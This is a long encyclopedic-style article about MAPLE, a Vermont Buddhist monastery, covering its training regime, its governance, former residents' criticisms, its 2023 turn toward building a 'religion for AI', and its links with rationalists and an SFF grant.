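# The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE): contemplative practice and AI risk

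## How MAPLE began and how its residents train

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a residential Buddhist training community in rural northern Vermont. Its residents follow a schedule of chanting, meditation and work under a head teacher, Soryu Forall. They believe that the major dangers facing humanity, including nuclear war and climate change, originate in the human mind, and that training minds is therefore a way to address them. Since 2023 the community has focused this effort mainly on artificial intelligence (AI), and it has attracted recruits and donations from people worried about AI risk. Some former residents say the training did them lasting harm.

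Most of the published detail about life at MAPLE comes from people who have lived there, and many of them have taken sides. The fullest account of its hours, sleep and numbers is a long letter published in July 2026 by a former resident who trained there from May 2020 to September 2023. The former resident now considers MAPLE a high-control group, one that controls its members' behaviour and thinking to an abusive degree, but the letter also lists benefits of the training. *The Case for MAPLE* (Goldenberg, 2026) answered the letter in November 2026. Goldenberg wrote it after more than five years in residence, including some time as Head of Operations.

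### Forall and the founding

Forall comes from Vermont and left home as a teenager to enter a Zen monastery in Japan, where his teacher was Shodo Harada. Lion's Roar's *Shodo Harada Roshi* identifies Harada as abbot of Sogenji in Okayama and an heir of the master Yamada Mumon. Both teachers belong to Rinzai, the branch of Zen that has students work on koans, phrases that seem to make no sense and that a student is supposed to understand only after giving up on reasoning them out. Forall was ordained in 1998.

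Forall then trained at three more monasteries, according to the Secular Buddhist Association's *Episode 227 :: Soryu Forall :: Center for Mindful Learning*. They were Hemis Gompa, a Tibetan Buddhist monastery in the far north of India; Xue Feng Si in eastern China, which belongs to Ch'an, the Chinese school from which Zen developed; and Sariputta Boudh Vihar in south India. He also took part in several Lakota ceremonies. According to the podcast Emerge, he spent a decade in intensive monastic training and has an economics degree from Williams College.

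The south Indian monastery where Forall served as head monk follows B. R. Ambedkar, an Indian reformer from the lowest caste who turned to Buddhism because it did not recognise caste. Ambedkar treated karma and rebirth as superstition and took nirvana to mean a society free of poverty and discrimination. According to a university profile, William & Mary's *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, MAPLE names Rinzai and Ambedkar Buddhism as its two special inspirations. Its hard meditative discipline probably comes from Rinzai, and its conviction that practice ought to change society from Ambedkar.

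Forall returned to Vermont in 2008. The Center for Mindful Learning, which he founded, taught mindfulness and became the monastery's legal and fundraising name. He worked closely on the founding with Shinzen Young, a meditation teacher who designed Unified Mindfulness, a secular system that combines meditation with scientific research. Forall helped Young develop and teach his methods. Young lectured at MAPLE and ordained most of its lay members, until the two sides ended their formal ties around 2022.

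The founding date depends on what one counts as MAPLE. William & Mary give 2008 in one paragraph and 2011 in another. According to the July 2026 letter, MAPLE has existed for "over 15 years", which fits either date. Annie Lowrey (2023) writes in *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending* that Forall created the monastery ten years earlier, so in about 2013. *3 cultural infrastructure ideas from MAPLE*, written by a resident, calls it "less than a decade old in its current form". Most likely, Forall returned home and began teaching in 2008, the community started in 2011, and it became a full residential monastery around 2013.

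MAPLE is now in Lowell, on land that the Global Ecovillage Network's *MAPLE* puts at 123 acres, but it used to be elsewhere. The Frederick Lenz Foundation's *Center For Mindful Learning* gives an address in the town of Johnson and records grants from 2017 and 2019, so the community probably moved no earlier than 2017. The university profile says MAPLE began in Lowell in 2011, but it seems to have assumed that the present address was also the original one.

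Two branches grew out of the Vermont house. OAK, in the San Francisco Bay Area, was starting up in 2019 and is no longer a branch. Willow, in Canada, had barely started when one trainee arrived in April 2020 and began following the schedule. That trainee moved to Vermont the same autumn and still considered Forall a teacher six years later. MAPLE groups its houses under the name CEDAR, the Community for the Experience and Development of Awakening and Responsibility.

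### What ordination does and does not confer

The Soul of AI podcast episode *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom* accurately introduces Forall as "an ordained Zen monk", but people outside Zen tend to read more into that description than people inside it do. Ordination is a commitment to the tradition. The candidate takes the precepts and receives a robe and a new name, and a further ceremony can make the person a priest. Dharma transmission is a separate and usually much later step, in which a teacher formally recognises that a student has understood the teaching and authorises the student to name successors. Zen traces each chain of transmission back to the Buddha, though the early links are legendary. Rinzai has its own form of transmission, a seal of approval for those who complete the koan curriculum.

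Harada belongs to such a chain, but neither Forall nor anyone else at MAPLE does, according to Herschel (2025) in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*. Herschel lived there from 2019 to 2021, returned for six months in 2022 and worked remotely for the organisation through 2023. Herschel thinks MAPLE practises Rinzai "in spirit" and is careful not to exploit the name of Zen.

Readers of that post argued over whether this matters. A Zen practitioner who had met Forall several times was sure that he had taken the precepts but unsure whether he had become a priest. Another participant understood that Young had given Forall permission to teach. The practitioner worried because awakening can be harrowing and students have to trust the teacher guiding them through it. Certification by the teacher's own teacher gives students some reason for that trust. Without it, the practitioner argued,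 a teacher's authority is charismatic, meaning that he leads because people follow him. Others replied that many respected Western teachers also lack transmission, and that each has to earn confidence individually. They have a point, since in Japan transmission often does little more than pass a temple from father to son.

Transmission is therefore weak evidence of a teacher's quality. But without it, Forall has no lineage above him that could withdraw its approval. Young came closest to filling that role.

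### The day and the month

Each month, MAPLE's residents spend three "responsibility weeks" combining meditation with work for the community, and a fourth week on silent retreat.

In a responsibility week everyone wakes, chants, sits, exercises, eats, works and studies at the same times. According to the Center's description of itself, published by the Frederick Lenz Foundation, residents get up at 5 a.m. for chanting. The Meetup programme for a 2026 open day lists chanting at 5:30, silent meditation at 6:00 and breakfast at 6:30. Everyone wears dark, plain clothes and a sash that MAPLE supplies. The midday period for personal practice used to last two and a half hours and is now two. The letter's author mostly spent it napping, walking and socialising. Residents often study in the evening, with a live talk by Forall lasting one to three hours, a recording of an older talk, or a Buddhist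 scripture. In the winter of 2024 Forall planned to teach five evenings a week.

The work is part of the training and covers everything a small nonprofit needs, from accounting, marketing and admissions to cooking and cleaning. Residents are supposed to keep up their meditation while they work, going straight from sitting practice to a spreadsheet. MAPLE compares its working culture to a startup's. Each resident holds several roles, some of them tiny. *3 cultural infrastructure ideas from MAPLE* describes one person's job of writing down the announcements made at meals and posting them on Slack.

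Residents get one day off a week, twenty days of holiday a year and one retreat off. They may also spend up to seven days at a retreat somewhere else.

The Center says its residents do more than 2,000 hours of formal practice a year, or about five and a half hours a day. If they practised eleven hours a day during twelve week-long retreats, that would supply roughly 920 hours, and they would need a little under four hours on every other day of the year to make up the rest. That is a heavy load for people who also run an organisation, and it leaves them less time for other things.

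According to the July 2026 letter, the schedule cuts into residents' sleep. The timetable leaves at most seven hours a night for washing, settling and sleeping, and the letter's author estimates that most people slept about six. On retreat they slept about five, and were encouraged to meditate even later. These are one person's estimates, but they fit the 5 a.m. start. The author also recalls sleeping around eleven hours a night for the first two or three days of every holiday, as people with a sleep debt do. Herschel, who is less hostile to MAPLE, lists sleep deprivation among the standard techniques of monasteries East and West. The letter's author also encountered some sleep deprivation at another American monastery, and considers MAPLE stricter than most.

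### Retreats and interviews

During the monthly retreat, residents keep silence and meditate for most of the day. Each evening Forall gives an exhortation, a 1.5 to 2.5 hour talk that mixes Buddhist texts with his own teaching and his view of how the community is doing. The retreat ends with participants telling the whole group what they have learned. Some retreats last two weeks. The letter's author attended twenty-six retreats of one or two weeks each in three and a half years.

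Nearly every day of a retreat, each participant also has a private interview, in which Forall asks about their meditation and tells them how to continue. Most of the individual teaching happens in these interviews, which are an old practice in Zen. Developmental Spaces' *Monastic Academy* reports that MAPLE relies mostly on the *Daśabhūmika Sūtra*, a Mahayana scripture that sets out ten stages of development, to explain how practice matures over the years.

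The solitary retreat takes the same elements much further. For one to three months, a resident lives alone in a small cabin with a bed and a cushion. Helpers leave food without being seen. The resident sits for ten to fourteen hours a day and tries to maintain the meditation technique continuously from waking to sleeping. About four times a week, the resident has an interview of one to twenty minutes with Forall, who is the only person they speak to or look in the eye during the retreat.

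These retreats are voluntary, and residents are eager to do them. Between three and eight people a year do one, perhaps a quarter of the community. The letter's author did two, of 39 and 77 days, and the host of Emerge began one of about 80 days on the day the host released an interview with Forall. Zen monasteries seldom offer retreats of that length, and those that do usually hold them in a group with several teachers. At MAPLE, a student who is unusually vulnerable has one guide and nobody else to compare experiences with, which is why solitary retreats are so prominent in the later complaints.

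People can try the method without moving to Vermont by taking a six-week online course. The Monastic Academy says the course consists of twelve hours of live teaching plus at least half an hour of meditation a day. The first module is on the "planetary crisis".

### What it costs and what people say they gain

The training residency has no fee. Trainees cook, maintain the buildings and prepare retreats in return for a room, two vegan meals a day and Forall's teaching, and MAPLE encourages them to donate what they think the experience was worth. The profile by William & Mary also lists a coworking residency, for people who meditate twice a day and otherwise do their own jobs, and an AI residency for people building AI systems, at $1,500 to $2,500 a month. The profile says this price "includes a living stipend", so it is not entirely clear whether residents pay this amount or receive it. The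 Global Ecovillage Network lists a flat $2,500 a month, presumably for one of the paying tracks.

Almost no one at MAPLE is paid. The letter's author believed that the executive director and the groundskeeper eventually received small salaries and that the head teacher's post paid $30,000 a year, but never saw the accounts.

The most persuasive testimony to MAPLE's benefits comes from the critic, who is trying to keep others away and so has no motive to invent them. In the July 2026 letter, the critic credits MAPLE with lifelong friendships, freedom from old addictions, a stronger character and, for many residents, profound spiritual experiences. The critic calls going there the best decision of a lifetime and leaving the second best, and describes watching people become less anxious, more focused, physically healthier and able to take on chores without inner resistance.

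Other statements about MAPLE are warmer but carry less weight. In a glowing 2022 letter to MAPLE's board, *What is MAPLE to me?*, the same person looked forward to a "tsunami" of positive change spreading from the Vermont woods. The writer later said they had sent it within hours of a retreat ending, while the community was rallying to defend its teacher. Another resident compares MAPLE to rehab for people addicted to their own egos, and says they visit their parents every year after a decade of not speaking to them.

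Herschel is less enthusiastic, saying that most people arrive already traumatised and leave about as badly off as they came, "maybe a bit better". Nobody seems to have followed a whole intake of trainees from arrival to some years after leaving, so no one can say which of these experiences is typical.

New trainees still arrive with ambitious goals. In an online exchange (Meyers and Baez, 2026), Joshua Meyers said he wanted to help build an alternative to present-day science and technology. He thought this work would be dangerous if done badly, and he had entered monastic training to prepare his mind for it.

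### Who decides, and how many remain

MAPLE is a nonprofit, and Forall chairs its three-member board. According to the July letter, the other two members in mid-2026 were Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, and Maitrī Huffaker, who had lived at MAPLE for about five years and whose husband, Ānandabodhi Becker, was its executive director. The letter describes both board members as former students of Forall's. They replaced two members who resigned in 2023 after former residents sent the board a critical report.

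An executive director and a head monk, who keeps the timetable, serve below the board. Forall has the final say on significant decisions. The letter's author quotes him as telling the community, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." When some residents objected to the sudden turn to AI in 2023, he reportedly told them that their position was to execute and that ideas were for board members. Abbots often have the last word in monasteries, but it is less usual for the board legally responsible for overseeing an abbot to consist of him and two people he taught, one of them married to the executive director, who reports to the board.

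The community has shrunk. About thirty people lived there in May 2020 and about thirty-five at the peak. Lowrey found two dozen or so in 2023, the year a group of seven or eight left together, including the executive director at the time. An undated count by William & Mary lists nine residents, ten "villagers" (a looser form of membership) and Forall. By mid-2026 the letter's author put the full-time population at roughly ten. Some of the apparent decline may come from counting villagers in some years and not others, but a drop from thirty-five to ten is too large to explain that way entirely. MAPLE was recruiting newcomers that summer for a three-month cohort, and in November Goldenberg, one of its longest-serving residents, expected to leave within a few months.

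## MAPLE's case for contemplative training as a response to AI risk

In mid-2026, the ten or so people living at MAPLE were trying to work out a new religion, grounded in Buddhism, that would guide AI and the people who build it. One of Forall's students, who ordained as a monk in 2024 and returns to Vermont each year to train, summed up the reasoning in an online post that spring. The student argued that the AI problem is entirely religious, so its solution must be religious too, and that monasteries have historically been the best places to do that kind of work.

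### Why a monastery would work on AI

The argument starts with an old Buddhist teaching, which Forall's students learn, that mind comes before all things and makes them what they are. The student's example is mopping. Forall's first words to the student were that the mop was too dry, so it was pushing the dirt around instead of picking it up. Someone who pays attention to their intention while mopping will notice this. The student thinks the same is true of doing mathematics or using a computer system that seems to work whatever its user intends. Choosing to take part in the system is an intention, and most people make that choice without noticing.

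Forall is harsher about the ordinary mind. In a recorded talk in California in October 2020, he told newcomers that "this mind that we have cultivated and lived by, is not trustworthy", and that no model of the world they held was true.

Goldenberg makes the point in terms more familiar to people who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Goldenberg argues that a "fundamental bias" in the mind keeps producing such risks and that most people working on them ignore it. Goldenberg came to this view partly through the rationalists, a community concerned with AI risk and with correcting the mind's errors, after an invitation to a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality. Goldenberg thinks the rationalists had found something important but that their methods are not enough. Goldenberg sees the remedy as the spiritual attainment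 that monasteries cultivate, and believes a new monastery is needed today to deal with problems such as AI.

Forall also blames ideologies. He argues that people who call themselves secular are religious without knowing it. According to a former MAPLE AI fellow's summary of one of his videos, humanism holds human connection sacred, and scientific materialism assumes that reality is made of matter. On this view, beliefs about what exists influence what people value, so someone who thinks only matter is real will end up treating love and friendship as transactions.

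In The Integral Stage's *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom*, Forall applies this to technology. He sees a fanatical religion of "data-ism" emerging, whose followers feel compelled to create a digital superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whatever the consequences. If he is right, AI will inherit the beliefs of the people who build it and act on them with much more power than those people have.

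Part of this is plausible, since beliefs and competitive pressure affect what companies build, and a perfectly controllable AI would still do whatever its owners wanted. But materialists do not have to regard friendship as a transaction. Many think it consists of physical processes and is still valuable. Philosophers since David Hume have often held that facts alone cannot tell us what we ought to do, and the former fellow understood MAPLE to reject this view. The fellow found MAPLE's position interesting but wanted someone to design tests that could prove it wrong.

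A MAPLE resident wrote on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, that MAPLE exists "to help answer the question of what is good" and to help people describe the answer in mathematics. The resident had talked to mathematicians with promising ideas about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, but they seemed as confused as everyone else about which goals were right. The resident argued that mathematics can express a harmful goal as easily as a wholesome one, and that better models of society would not solve this because people could also use them for good or ill. MAPLE therefore starts by investigating directly, through practice, what is good and how to act accordingly.

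Another participant asked whether MAPLE had an advantage over all the moral philosophers who had already tried. The resident claimed a significant advantage over nearly all of Western philosophy, and suggested a visit to Vermont because this was easier to show than to explain. The participant also argued that what is good depends partly on material circumstances, which now change too fast for old answers to stay valid. The resident agreed, and admitted that MAPLE could not claim to be close to a solution and that the chances were slim. If what is good does depend partly on circumstances, the case for relying on ancient wisdom is weaker, because even a fully awakened person would have to do a lot of further work to find out what an AI should do.

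A bigger gap in the argument is that, even if meditation does make some people wise enough to guide AI, MAPLE still needs a way to tell who they are. Its students start from the premise that their own judgment is unreliable, so they are badly placed to judge their teacher. According to the July 2026 letter, Forall decides in practice what counts as clarity and what counts as delusion, and a student who feels clear but disagrees with MAPLE has not really become clear. The student with the mop says anyone can come and test the practices for themselves, but if only agreement counts as success, the test cannot come out against MAPLE.

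### The 2023 change of mission

MAPLE used to present itself as a "vow accelerator", where people matured and discovered their purpose before leaving to pursue it. Forall's talks covered climate change, nuclear war, species extinction and societal collapse, and over the years they focused more on AI.

In spring 2023, according to the letter, Forall suddenly changed the curriculum, mission and strategy to focus much more narrowly on AI. The new aim was a superintelligent AI that would "turn the world into a monastery" and liberate all beings. Some residents and leaders questioned the ethics of that aim and the way Forall had imposed it on them. Residents joked that in practice it would mean turning Forall's mind into an AI god. The aim raises a serious difficulty because most people do not want to live in a monastery, and a superintelligence committed to one religion's idea of liberation might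 not let them refuse.

The letter lists other ambitions from MAPLE's history, including founding the next world religion, opening 500 monasteries within fifty years and leading a world government with its own military. MAPLE's public descriptions are milder. Developmental Spaces describes an effort to build "trustworthy systems for human and artificial intelligence". According to Simonsen's episode notes for *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, Forall guides the community to develop the wisdom, compassion and power needed to create AI systems that care for all life. On The Integral Stage, he discussed an "Artificial Wisdom" system that would temper and direct other AI.

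These statements leave unclear whether MAPLE would build an AI itself, advise the people who build one, or convert them. In MAPLE's quarterly report for summer 2025, Forall wrote that solving global problems takes an organisation whose ideology lets the "global mind" grieve fully enough to become wise. He put the share of such organisations at less than 1% of 1% of 1% of 1%, or one in a hundred million, and added that there might be just one.

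### How the religion is supposed to spread

The clearest account of how MAPLE intends to gain influence comes from the former AI fellow, who called it a personal interpretation and said that MAPLE's online course was probably more accurate. The fellow thinks MAPLE wants to develop an ideology powerful enough to spread among influential people and change how they act. According to the fellow, MAPLE is still designing this "trustworthy religion" and is not trying to grow yet. Later it will offer the religion to "cyborgs", by which the fellow means people who use AI so closely in their work that it is almost an extra part of their brain.

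The fellow expects such people to become much more productive than everyone else, but also lonelier and more confused. They would be the first to find that traditional sources of meaning no longer helped them, so they would be the most willing to try a new religion. Since they would also have a lot of power, the future would depend on how kind and wise they were.

The plan assumes that AI will change society gradually. The fellow sets aside the scenario in which AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. The plan also assumes that confused and powerful people will choose this religion over its many rivals, including the secular ideologies they already hold. Shared beliefs help large numbers of people cooperate, and the fellow is right that companies racing to build AI face a cooperation problem as well as a technical one. But a religion would have to convert most of the competitors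 to stop a race. If it converted only the most scrupulous, they might slow down while the others carried on.

MAPLE went viral after Forall, who hopes to "conquer" Silicon Valley, warned that AI threatens human consciousness, according to LiFO's *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* (2026), a Greek article whose title calls the group a sect. This attention falls far short of changing what AI companies do.

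### The cyborgregore

MAPLE uses its own word, "cyborgregore" or "cybregor", for the thing that its religion is supposed to guide. The word combines "cyborg" with "egregore", an occult term for a mind that a group of people creates together.

The word has an ordinary use. A social media platform, for example, can behave in ways that none of its engineers or users intend. Its algorithm influences what people post, and their posts influence the algorithm. It makes sense to study what the whole pattern of machines, people and institutions tends to produce, and this doesn't require supposing that the pattern is conscious.

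Forall seems to mean more than this. According to the July 2026 letter, he told the community that he had entered samadhi, a state of deep meditative absorption, and read the collective mind of the world's AI systems, using powers that masters usually use to read other people's minds. He reported that these systems were "definitely suffering". The letter also says he teaches that only MAPLE can cultivate the collective mind needed to create a "cyborg guru", which would lead other cyborgregores towards wisdom and compassion. The letter's author says that MAPLE developed this doctrine after the author left in 2023 and does not share it with outsiders, so this part of the letter relies on other people's reports.

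A current resident objected that the letter made the cyborgregore sound like a mystical being, when it was "a useful word for something that clearly needs a name", and pointed to an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit that discusses similar ideas. The letter's author seriously considered retracting the passage and agreed that people could discuss the concept without mysticism. But the author replied that Forall had gone further by claiming to have contacted these minds in meditation and confirmed their suffering. The author also recalled Forall telling residents that spirits they had invoked were displeased with their chanting. The author kept the claim but changed "semi-supernatural deity" to "semi-supernatural entity".

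Another reader asked the resident how the contact was supposed to have happened. If the answer was telepathy, then "supernatural" was a fair description.

The best evidence on this point comes from MAPLE's own website, which publishes "MAPLE Tales", residents' stories about moments of teaching with Forall. According to the letter, Forall edits them. In one, a resident describes merging in meditation with "the mind of the machine", a cybregor that drives a global system of destruction. The resident says that some of it then got stuck in them, and that they became exhausted and had strange physical symptoms and emotions that were hard to control. The story shows that at least one resident took contact with a cybregor literally, and that MAPLE was willing to publish the account. It does not prove what Forall said about his own experience, because it describes someone else's. The current resident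 may well use "cybregor" in its ordinary sense, while others at MAPLE do not.

Whether AI systems can suffer is a serious question, and people who have never meditated ask it too. But Forall's answer offers them no evidence they can check. Another person who concluded through meditation that the cyborgregore is happy would have an equally good claim to be right.

### Forall's views on human extinction

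The letter's author claims that Forall considers killing every human being ethically defensible if it would protect the rest of life. The author says Forall told residents many times that this had been his purpose in life from about age nine to nineteen. He gave it up when he came to see awakening all beings as a better goal.

The letter links to a recording and transcript of a talk in which Forall remembers telling people about this intention as a young man. He says they recoiled because they could see that he meant it, and he concluded that no human being could be trusted. The recording is good evidence that Forall tells this story about his youth, but much weaker evidence of what he thinks now, because teachers often describe their early convictions to show how much they have changed. The claim that he still finds the idea defensible seems to depend on what the author heard him say on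 other occasions.

Another former resident, more sympathetic to MAPLE, thought the letter's factual claims were broadly true but disagreed with some of its tone and implications. Forall's public teaching is very different from his youthful aim. According to Simonsen, Forall teaches that ethics begins with protecting life on Earth.

That teaching does not specify how much human life counts compared with other life, and someone would need to know this before letting MAPLE guide a powerful AI. An AI that cared for all life would often face conflicts between people and other species. "Caring for all life" would be a much less reassuring goal if the AI's teachers thought that human extinction could be justified in principle.

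### Whether the strategy could work

Herschel wrote in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* that critics should address MAPLE's strategy instead of making "sneering appeals to Western secular culture". In the discussion that followed, Herschel thought the strategy might be plausible in principle but did not endorse it.

One reader took up the challenge and argued that nobody saves the world by doing inward-looking work at a monastery. The reader said that people who greatly inspire others rarely start out as pupils in a school for it. Even if MAPLE did produce some exceptionally virtuous people, the reader added, they would not be famous, powerful or especially skilled, so it was unclear how they would have much influence. Herschel replied that many religious leaders did train in established institutions, and that musicians get coaching in every part of performance. The former AI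 fellow replied that MAPLE's influence would come through the ideology, which powerful people could adopt without training there for years.

The fellow's reply answers the objection only if the religion spreads. Far more small religious movements must have faded away than changed history, and we remember the exceptions because they succeeded. MAPLE's own record is discouraging. Many hundreds of people have passed through it, but its resident population has fallen by more than two thirds from its peak. A reader summarised the post as saying that MAPLE traumatises too many people and produces too few "saints" to make its methods worthwhile, and Herschel accepted the summary as accurate enough.

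Other readers disliked the argument that the mission justified the harm. One compared it to "Pascal's abuser", someone who does obvious harm and excuses it with a tiny chance of saving the world. Herschel admitted that this might be a flaw in the argument, and suggested comparing MAPLE to competitive bodybuilding or founding a startup, where most people burn out and a few achieve something extraordinary. The comparison holds only if people know the odds when they join, and Herschel conceded that MAPLE does not tell recruits to expect psychological damage.

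Another critic argued that a community like the one in the letter was very unlikely to make good progress on AI safety, or on most other intellectual work. This is a strong objection to any plan for technical research at MAPLE, because researchers need sleep and the freedom to tell the person in charge that he is wrong. The timetable that Developmental Spaces quotes also gives the main working periods to "either non-profit work or intensive practice", so any research would have to compete for time with tasks such as accounting and fundraising. The objection has less force against the plan to design a religion, since monks have written scripture and philosophy under hard schedules for centuries. But a religion meant to correct humanity's errors would still benefit from members who felt free to criticize it.

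One reader of the letter asked how MAPLE intended to build a superintelligence, whether it would hire AI researchers or buy computing clusters, and by when. Neither MAPLE's published goals nor its defenders' arguments include such a plan.

MAPLE's work on AI has been teaching, through Forall's talks, the online course, the AI residency, and a podcast, Monastic Academy's *Buddhism for AI* (2025), whose 49-minute first episode is about what AI is. MAPLE does not appear to have released an AI model, a dataset, a technical paper, or the mathematical description of goodness that the resident on LessWrong hoped for. If the former fellow is right about the strategy, this lack of technical work matters less, because AI developers who adopted the religion would do that work. MAPLE would then depend almost entirely on persuading people in the AI world to take it seriously.

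## MAPLE's links with AI researchers, rationalists and donors

AI researchers have gone on retreat at MAPLE, and a fund that supports work on AI risk has backed its California branch. Most of the known ties were slight, such as a week's visit or a single grant. The closer ties were with people who came for their own reasons and stayed.

### Visitors and programmes

Lowrey opens her 2023 profile for the Atlantic with Forall telling his residents the history of humanity as a series of revolutions. In his account, the first gave people stories and gods, and a much later one began the destruction of life on Earth. The latest is AI, the work of Silicon Valley's "crazy suicide wizards", and he sees no reason to think it will preserve humanity. Lowrey writes that "a number of important researchers" think it matters what a monk in remote Vermont thinks about AI. The summary of a French version, Lowrey's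 *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"* (2023), published in the weekly Courrier international, goes a little further and says that many experts listen to Forall and attend retreats at his monastery.

"Many" and "a number" are imprecise, and attending a retreat is weak evidence of agreement, because a researcher can spend a silent week in Vermont for the meditation and have no interest in a religion for AI. Abram Demski, who worked on AI alignment theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the few people who have been named publicly. A former employee of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops, believed that Demski had been on a MAPLE retreat or two and had written favorably about it, but was not certain.

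A New Yorker reporter visited in 2026 to research another article.

Developmental Spaces describes MAPLE's AI residency as coaching and mentorship on how careful development of AI could benefit all life on Earth. This sounds closer to spiritual direction than to a research post. MAPLE has also had at least one AI fellow, the person who explained its strategy. It is unclear whether the fellowship and the residency were the same programme.

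The Monastic Academy's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has the slogan "Building a religion for AI" and fifteen projects. One is a copy of exllama, software written by others for running the Llama language model with less memory. The most popular is code to accompany a guide to logical induction for software engineers. Logical induction is a method, published by MIRI researchers in 2016, for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and improving them over time. Alignment researchers care about it because any real reasoner has to act on some mathematical beliefs before it can prove them. So someone at MAPLE understood a difficult piece of alignment theory well enough to help teach it. This work is useful, but it explains an existing idea and reached few people, since the page had 41 followers.

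Forall's appearance on The Soul of AI probably reached even fewer engineers, because The Integral Stage, which makes the series, mostly covers philosophy and spirituality.

MAPLE's most recent outreach has little to do with AI. In March 2026 the Monastic Academy (2026) announced the Mobile Monastery, in which a small team of trainees tours the United States and Canada giving workshops on meditation, leadership, mindful movement, connection with nature and relating to other people. The first month's stops were Boston and Shutesbury in Massachusetts, MAPLE's home town of Lowell, and Montreal. The tour was modelled on the Chautauqua, a travelling lecture and entertainment show popular in America a century ago. Boston and Montreal both have large AI research communities, but the announcement was aimed at the general public. Its only allusion to AI was MAPLE's stated mission to "scale wisdom and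 compassion through emerging technologies". The tour doesn't fit well with a strategy that depends on converting the people who build AI, unless it was mainly a way to find recruits and donors.

### The argument over CFAR

In 2021 a writer on LessWrong claimed there was a "significant degree of overlap" between people who had worked with or at CFAR and people at the Monastic Academy. The post criticized CFAR, so the claim could suggest that the two organizations also shared a problem.

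Two former CFAR employees disputed this claim. One of them, Ren, had trained at MAPLE after leaving CFAR and knew of only one other employee who had done so, a colleague who served a two-month apprenticeship a couple of years after leaving. People from CFAR's wider circle sometimes visited for about a week. Some graduates of CFAR's workshops had trained at MAPLE or its California branch, OAK, but Ren would not describe most of them as people who had worked with or at CFAR. Ren also objected that the sentence's placement made it look like an argument for something the writer had not stated.

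The other former employee wrote that CFAR and MAPLE had run no events together, had not advertised or endorsed each other, and had no steady flow of members in either direction. The employee added that none of CFAR's past or present leaders had been deeply involved with MAPLE. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, had talked to MAPLE people for a fair number of hours, but far fewer than she had spent with several other groups. The employee and another former staff member had actively opposed MAPLE's marketing to rationalists and its claim to be an effective charity.

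This witness had been out of touch with CFAR since about the beginning of 2019, just when OAK was starting up in the same part of California, which leaves a real gap in the account. But someone who was more involved with CFAR from 2019 onwards read the account and thought it was correct, and the writer of the original post thanked the witness and added a link to it.

The critics were right about CFAR as an organisation, but the original claim is more plausible when applied to MAPLE. CFAR had hundreds of workshop graduates, so losing five of them to a monastery would have made little difference to it, whereas five people would have been a seventh of MAPLE at its largest. Herschel, the former resident who later wrote about MAPLE's strategy, had been to a CFAR workshop, and Goldenberg came to MAPLE's ideas partly through an invitation to one. A few rationalists could therefore matter a good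 deal to MAPLE, even though it was of very little importance to their community.

Ren did not dismiss the suspicion entirely. Ren thought the gap between the two worldviews was large, but found it interesting that former CFAR staff, three by Ren's count, had turned to traditional religion. Ren also admitted that MAPLE "gives off the same smells" as the things the post complained about.

### Effective altruists who trained there

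MAPLE has also drawn people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, including work on AI risk. The student whom Forall corrected for mopping with a dry mop wrote the fullest account, in a spring 2026 post on the movement's forum.

Before MAPLE, the student had spent three years building local effective altruism groups, with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had helped run an AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research. Effective altruism had given the student something to do when they were a directionless philosophy undergraduate. Its basic question, how to do the most good, kept making the student give up answers they had settled on. MAPLE's morning chant contains a similar question, about how to devote oneself wholly to love for the sake of every living being. The student says they learned at MAPLE to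 live with such a question, whereas effective altruism had mainly taught them to act on it.

The student found it hard at first to combine the two. In 2020 they held an online event to bring effective altruists and Buddhists together, and were so nervous that they fainted while hosting. They attributed this to doubt about whether they should be doing it at all. By 2026 they were comfortable enough to thank both communities as "ethics-focused religions". That description reflects Forall's view of secular movements, and many effective altruists would reject it. The post seems to have drawn little response on the forum.

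The student's account is honest and specific, but they wrote it during a stay at MAPLE and expect to return every year. It shows that someone can value both kinds of training, but not that MAPLE made anyone better at reducing AI risk. The student gives no example of the meditation changing a decision about AI.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant

MAPLE's clearest institutional link to the AI risk world is a single grant made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF advises donors who want to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $100,000 to the Center for Mindful Learning for general support of OAK (given there as "Optimizing Awakening and Kindness").

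The funder was SFF's own donor-advised fund, an account held at a larger charity from which SFF recommends gifts. Tallinn also made fifteen grants in his own name in that round, none of them to OAK. But SFF had started that year with about $2 million of Tallinn's money, which it received through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

SFF's fund gave $920,000 to fourteen organisations in the round, and only the Longevity Research Institute and CFAR received more from it than OAK. The research group AI Impacts received $70,000 from the same fund.

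SFF chooses grants through what it calls the S-Process. Assessors called Recommenders each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, at different levels of funding. The funders make similar estimates about the Recommenders, and these estimates determine how much weight each Recommender's opinion gets. A spreadsheet combines the numbers by simulating many ways of delegating the money, and in 2019 the funders could then adjust the result. Any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant.

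The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. The process is meant to favour organisations that at least one Recommender is excited about. The OAK grant therefore probably means that somebody was keen on it, and certainly means that none of the six participants vetoed it. The five who agreed to be named included two leading rationalists, Andrew Critch, who co-founded both CFAR and SFF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

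A third Recommender, Alex Flint, was a graduate of CFAR's workshops who had become more deeply involved with MAPLE by 2021, according to the former CFAR employee who disputed the overlap. It is unclear whether Flint was already involved in 2019. SFF did not publish individual ratings of OAK or a reason for the grant, so there is no basis for saying that he was behind it.

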